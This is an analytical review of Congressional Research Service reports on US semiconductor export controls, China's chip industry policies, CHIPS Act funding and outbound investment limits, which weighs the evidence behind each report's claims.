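Closing gaps in the controls only makes sense if the controls are worth having, and R48642 sets out two views on whether they are. People who want to remove controls say sales help US companies compete and may keep Chinese firms reliant on American chips. Some also argue that controls push China to develop its own technology. Their opponents say selling advanced chips gives China what it can't yet make itself and narrows the US lead.

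The evidence for the first view comes mainly from interested parties. One of Sutter's footnotes cites the head of Nvidia, who said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. If he is right, Chinese buyers may have turned to domestic suppliers, as this view predicts, but they might have done so even without the controls.

Sutter responds that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance, and that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms improve. This is a good reason to doubt that reliance would last. It's a weaker answer to the claim that controls push China toward self-reliance, since they could have sped up a policy that already existed.

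In support of the second view, she reports that China has pressed the United States to relax its controls on HBM, which suggests that the shortage is real. She doesn't rebut this view. A skeptic could point out that R48642 gives no figure for how much the H20 would have added to China's computing power.

Sutter also does not estimate what the controls as a whole have achieved, which would require comparing China's chips and AI models with what China would have had without the controls. Neither side can show that it is right without information on China's progress, including whether Chinese firms can make enough chips of consistent quality. Sutter suggests that Congress could direct BIS to report on this.

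Later events have weakened the reliance argument more. When the United States offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20, Beijing held up large-scale imports. It is hard to make China dependent on American chips if its government turns away the ones its companies have ordered. This also limited how much the sales could reduce China's shortage, but Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad suggests they still wanted more than they had at home.

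### Neutral wording and pointed examples

One of Sutter's footnotes shows how CRS's style differs from a congressional committee's. She writes that BIS "reportedly licensed exports valued at over $25 billion" to companies on the Entity List in early 2022. The House Foreign Affairs Committee press release she cites is titled "BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies." Her wording is calmer, but she doesn't explain why her figure differs from the committee's.

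Sutter's wording is gentle and she never gives her own opinion of BIS, but the facts she chooses could easily leave a reader with a low one. She attributes to "some critics" the charge that BIS has been slow to act, then supports it with examples. One is AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Until December 2024, BIS kept AMEC on a list of trusted buyers who could receive certain dual-use goods without individual licenses. She also reports that BIS learned of the factories making Huawei's AI chips and didn't list them for restrictions.

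### What has happened to the options

One of Sutter's options is for Congress to write the BIS rules issued since 2022 into law, to protect them from pressure by China and industry. The case for this is stronger now that BIS has suspended the affiliates rule in a trade deal and loosened its policy on the H200. But it could also make the rules harder to update, a drawback she doesn't discuss. If Congress had put the October 2022 chip limits into law, BIS might have needed a new law to stop sales of the A800 and H800.

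BIS has partly adopted another idea from her list. A Senate amendment would have made exporters certify that US buyers had first refusal on advanced chips and that sales abroad would not create a backlog. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips has similar conditions (Federal Register, 2026). It also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. These conditions protect American customers from shortages, but they don't address how China uses its share.

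Better reporting is the option that has advanced furthest. P.L. 119-34 requires annual reports that cover BIS's licenses and its checks on foreign buyers. Sutter notes that Congress could examine these reports regularly and ask for the data behind them, including BIS's decisions on how to classify particular products. She adds that BIS has not published its annual report on trade with China since 2022. The new law doesn't necessarily fill that gap for the public, because its reports go to Congress. The H200 license records became public in November 2026 only because a committee chairman decided to release them.

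## Explaining China's chip industry and the CHIPS Act

BIS writes its controls to slow a chip industry that China's government has been building up since 2014. Karen Sutter explains the government's methods in *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (R46767, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report she wrote alone.

In June 2014, China's government published a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. It wanted domestic production to meet 70% of the country's demand by 2025, and later set a goal of 80% by 2030, which includes chips that foreign companies make in China. *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (Sutter, Sargent and Singh, 2023) reports that factories in China met 16.7% of the country's demand in 2021, but Chinese companies met only 6.6%. China can therefore move toward its target by attracting foreign factories, even if its own companies don't improve.

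### How China draws in foreign technology

An August 2020 policy notice offers larger tax breaks for more advanced chips. The industry labels each generation of chips by its "node" in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. Production lines at 28 nm or below are exempt from corporate income tax for ten years, and lines at 65 nm or below are exempt for five. Many chipmakers can also import equipment and materials duty-free. But the duty exemption covers only goods that China can't produce, so a foreign supplier's customers lose it once a Chinese rival can make comparable goods.

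To qualify for the tax break, a company must be a separate legal entity registered in China and hold patents there (at least ten for equipment makers). Under guidance from March 2021, the Chinese business must own the patents, and nobody outside China may own or control them at the same time. A foreign company that wants the tax break must therefore permanently transfer technology to its Chinese affiliate.

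Sutter argues that this may violate the January 2020 trade deal, in which China agreed not to make technology transfer a condition of receiving advantages. Her evidence is good because the conditions are in published Chinese documents, though some were drafts and she relied on an informal translation. Companies can also avoid the conditions by giving up the benefits.

State funds pay for foreign technology more directly. In 2017, a state-backed leasing company agreed to provide $1.2 billion for equipment SMIC was importing. Regulators have also applied pressure. In 2015, China fined Qualcomm $975 million in an antitrust case and required it to license its essential 3G and 4G patents to Chinese companies. Qualcomm also had to enter a joint venture with the Guizhou provincial government to make server chips.

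It is less clear how often China requires such partnerships. In R46767, Sutter writes of "pressure to engage in joint ventures." In the later Congressional Research Service (CRS) report R48642, she says China requires firms in strategic sectors, including chips, to use a partner tied to the government, which could let technology leak. Her source is a chapter she wrote outside CRS, "Foreign Technology Transfer Through Commerce," in a 2021 Routledge book. It would be worth checking the chapter's evidence before relying on the stronger claim.

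In September 2023, Sutter and colleagues put China's outlays on chips at "an estimated $322 billion to date," a figure better read as a total of announcements than as money spent. According to their footnote, it combines about $150 billion announced for a first national fund, $29 billion for a second, and $143 billion that China was reportedly planning in December 2022. They also cite a report that the $143 billion plan might be on hold. Five months earlier, Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, had given a figure of about $150 billion to date, with another $145 billion under consideration.

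### What the equipment figures leave out

US companies supply many of the machines that Chinese chip factories use. According to R48642, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose nearly fivefold, from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024.

These figures leave out US sales to China through third markets. For example, the Justice Department has been investigating whether Applied Materials sold equipment to SMIC through a subsidiary in South Korea.

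The 38% fall since 2021 is hard to attribute to the controls because of its timing. About two-thirds of it came in 2022, and BIS didn't impose its broad equipment controls until October of that year. Earlier restrictions on SMIC and other companies may have contributed, and Chinese buyers may have stocked up in 2021. Some may also have switched to Japanese or Dutch suppliers, since Sutter and colleagues cite reports that Chinese purchases of imported equipment were rising sharply in early 2023.

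A dollar total also doesn't show which machines China bought. The controls could be working while China spends billions on older equipment, or failing while it spends less but still gets the few advanced machines it needs.

### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The United States had about 36% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2020. Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022. Sargent and colleagues break down its $52.7 billion as follows:

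| Purpose | Amount | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping factories | $39 billion | Commerce |
| Research and development | $11 billion | Commerce |
| Military chip research and prototyping | $2 billion | Defense |
| Work with foreign governments on supply chains and secure telecommunications | $500 million | State |
| Workforce training | $200 million | National Science Foundation |

The factory money includes $2 billion for older types of chips. Commerce may also use up to $6 billion of the factory money to cover the cost of up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. In addition to the $52.7 billion, the act provides a tax credit, originally 25% of the cost of factories and equipment.

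### The limits on expansion in China

Companies that take CHIPS Act money accept limits on their business in China for ten years. Sutter and colleagues say in R47558 that recipients may not produce chips there below the 28 nm node. Their summary of Commerce's September 2023 rule is narrower. In it, they describe limits on expanding factories but don't say that existing advanced lines must close.

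The rule restricts new and expanded factories for older chips. Recipients can't add cleanrooms or production lines that increase a plant's capacity by more than 10%, but plants already under construction count as existing ones. The rule also bars joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign entities where national security is at stake, but lets existing agreements continue. Commerce can waive repayment for a company that breaks the expansion limits if the company agrees to fix the problem and does so.

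The CRS specialists' main criticism is that the United States treats 28 nm as old technology while China rewards it as advanced. A company could take a US grant, expand modestly at 28 nm in China and pay no Chinese income tax on that production line for ten years. The specialists worry that China could come to dominate these chips, which are used in cars, phones and household devices, and then move up to more advanced ones. Industry experts told CRS that each new node reuses about 80% of the technology from earlier ones.

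That supports the worry about China moving beyond 28 nm, but one of the report's footnotes weakens it. After 28 nm, leading manufacturers switched to three-dimensional transistors, which required substantial changes to the manufacturing process and raised costs. Other countries could come to depend on China for 28 nm chips even if China never makes that switch, so dependence is the better reason for concern.

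### Subsidies alongside controls and foreign programs

CRS treats the subsidies as a way to promote US chipmaking and the export controls as a way to protect it. The expansion limits do both, because they attach restrictions on China to money for American factories. But Sutter and colleagues point out that a subsidy also frees up a company's own cash, and there are few conditions on where the company can invest it.

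They call the nearly $53 billion large by US standards but small beside what other governments have offered. India, for instance, will fund up to half the cost of a chip factory. They also mention a $450 billion commitment in South Korea through 2030, but that figure comes from a survey of 153 companies and doesn't measure government support. The $53 billion also excludes the US tax credit. The comparison therefore shows that the United States has plenty of competition, but not how much more other governments spend.

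If every government subsidizes chip factories, the world could end up with too many. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (R49031), a 2026 Congressional Research Service report, suggests that Congress could push for coordination with allies. For now, demand is very strong. Worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, according to the report.

### Awards and government shareholdings by 2026

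By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects. About 59% of the money was for the most advanced logic chips and 20% for advanced memory. Only 10% was for current-generation and older chips, so the program has done little about the 28 nm problem.

R49031 came out on July 14, 2026. Three weeks later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *Semiconductors* (2026), which is the better source for totals. GAO counted about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects at 24 companies. CRS listed Bosch and Powerex as still waiting for final awards in June, but GAO's count, which runs to July 15, includes awards to both.

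Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, and 60% of that went to Intel. Other companies mostly get paid when they reach construction milestones. In August 2025, the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel, including $3.2 billion from a military chip program, in return for 9.9% of the company. Commerce then dropped Intel's remaining milestones and counted its six projects as complete, because Intel had already spent enough to qualify. But Intel is still building its Ohio factory and has delayed its opening from 2026 to 2030, so the amount paid out is a poor measure of how much construction has finished.

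The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to the plan before the deal. ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) argued that the grants exist to close the cost gap between the United States and other countries. A company that pays for its grant with shares gets less help with that gap.

The deal gives Intel a reason to keep making chips. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government's original stake has also done very well, reaching about $36 billion in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*, but that return doesn't address ITIF's objection, which was about the cost of building factories.

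Commerce has since taken equity in USA Rare Earth and Vulcan Elements, which make magnets, and in affiliates of the metal refiner Crucible Metals. It has also canceled $7.8 billion in research awards, mostly for a national semiconductor center. R49031, which covers only the factory program, reports no canceled awards.

In 2025, Congress raised the tax credit to 35%. Unless Congress extends the deadline, only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026, qualify.

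### Limits on investment in China

American investors can also help build China's chip industry. *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (IF12629, 2026), by Cathleen Cimino-Isaacs and Sutter of the Congressional Research Service, covers the rules on such investment. Since January 2025, the Treasury has banned some US investments in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology, and has required investors to report others. It doesn't review deals one by one, so investors have to work out which rules apply. In December 2025, Congress wrote much of this program into law for seven years and extended it to five more countries, including Russia and Iran.

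The rules exempt publicly traded securities and some fund investments. Cimino-Isaacs and Sutter ask whether such exceptions could help China develop dual-use technology. That question is more pressing given the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (IF11284, 2026). US private equity investment in China fell from $140 billion in 2019 to less than $1 billion by 2024, before the Treasury program took effect. But US holdings of mainland Chinese and Hong Kong securities rose by $150 billion in the year to May 2026, to $509.9 billion.

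The program thus restricts a kind of investment that had already collapsed and largely exempts one that is growing. The Treasury defends this by saying it is targeting investments that bring expertise as well as money, which buying listed shares rarely does. The $509.9 billion figure also covers all industries, and rising prices may explain part of the increase.

### Trading delays for delays

The investment limits are now in statute, so the administration can't suspend them in a trade deal as easily as it can a BIS rule. IF12629 doesn't discuss the trade talks, but Sutter does in IF11284, which she wrote alone. In the August 2026 version, she writes that US officials have sought to delay Chinese measures by delaying American ones. Her examples are the suspended affiliates rule and the postponed tariffs on Chinese chips and ships. The chip tariffs would have addressed some of the concerns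 about older chips that CRS raised in 2023.

Sutter warns that this bargaining may distract from deeper problems with China's trade practices. She also notes that China has offered to buy aircraft, beef and soybeans, which it normally buys but had held off buying during the talks. If so, the United States is partly bargaining to regain trade it already had.

Sutter reports two objections that seem to conflict. Some people argue that earlier administrations also delayed actions to help talks along, and lost leverage by doing so. Former officials in R48642 object that the United States used to refuse such bargains. Both can be right if earlier administrations postponed tariffs and other trade measures but refused to bargain over export controls. Sutter doesn't say whether they did.

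The best argument for the delays is that China can do a lot of damage by cutting off rare earths, which US manufacturers need for magnets. Sutter says that US pressure on China to ease its rare earth controls has had limited results, but she doesn't estimate what a longer cutoff would have cost. Without that estimate, it is hard to judge whether the United States gave up too much. The CHIPS Act money now going to American magnet makers could eventually make such trades less necessary.
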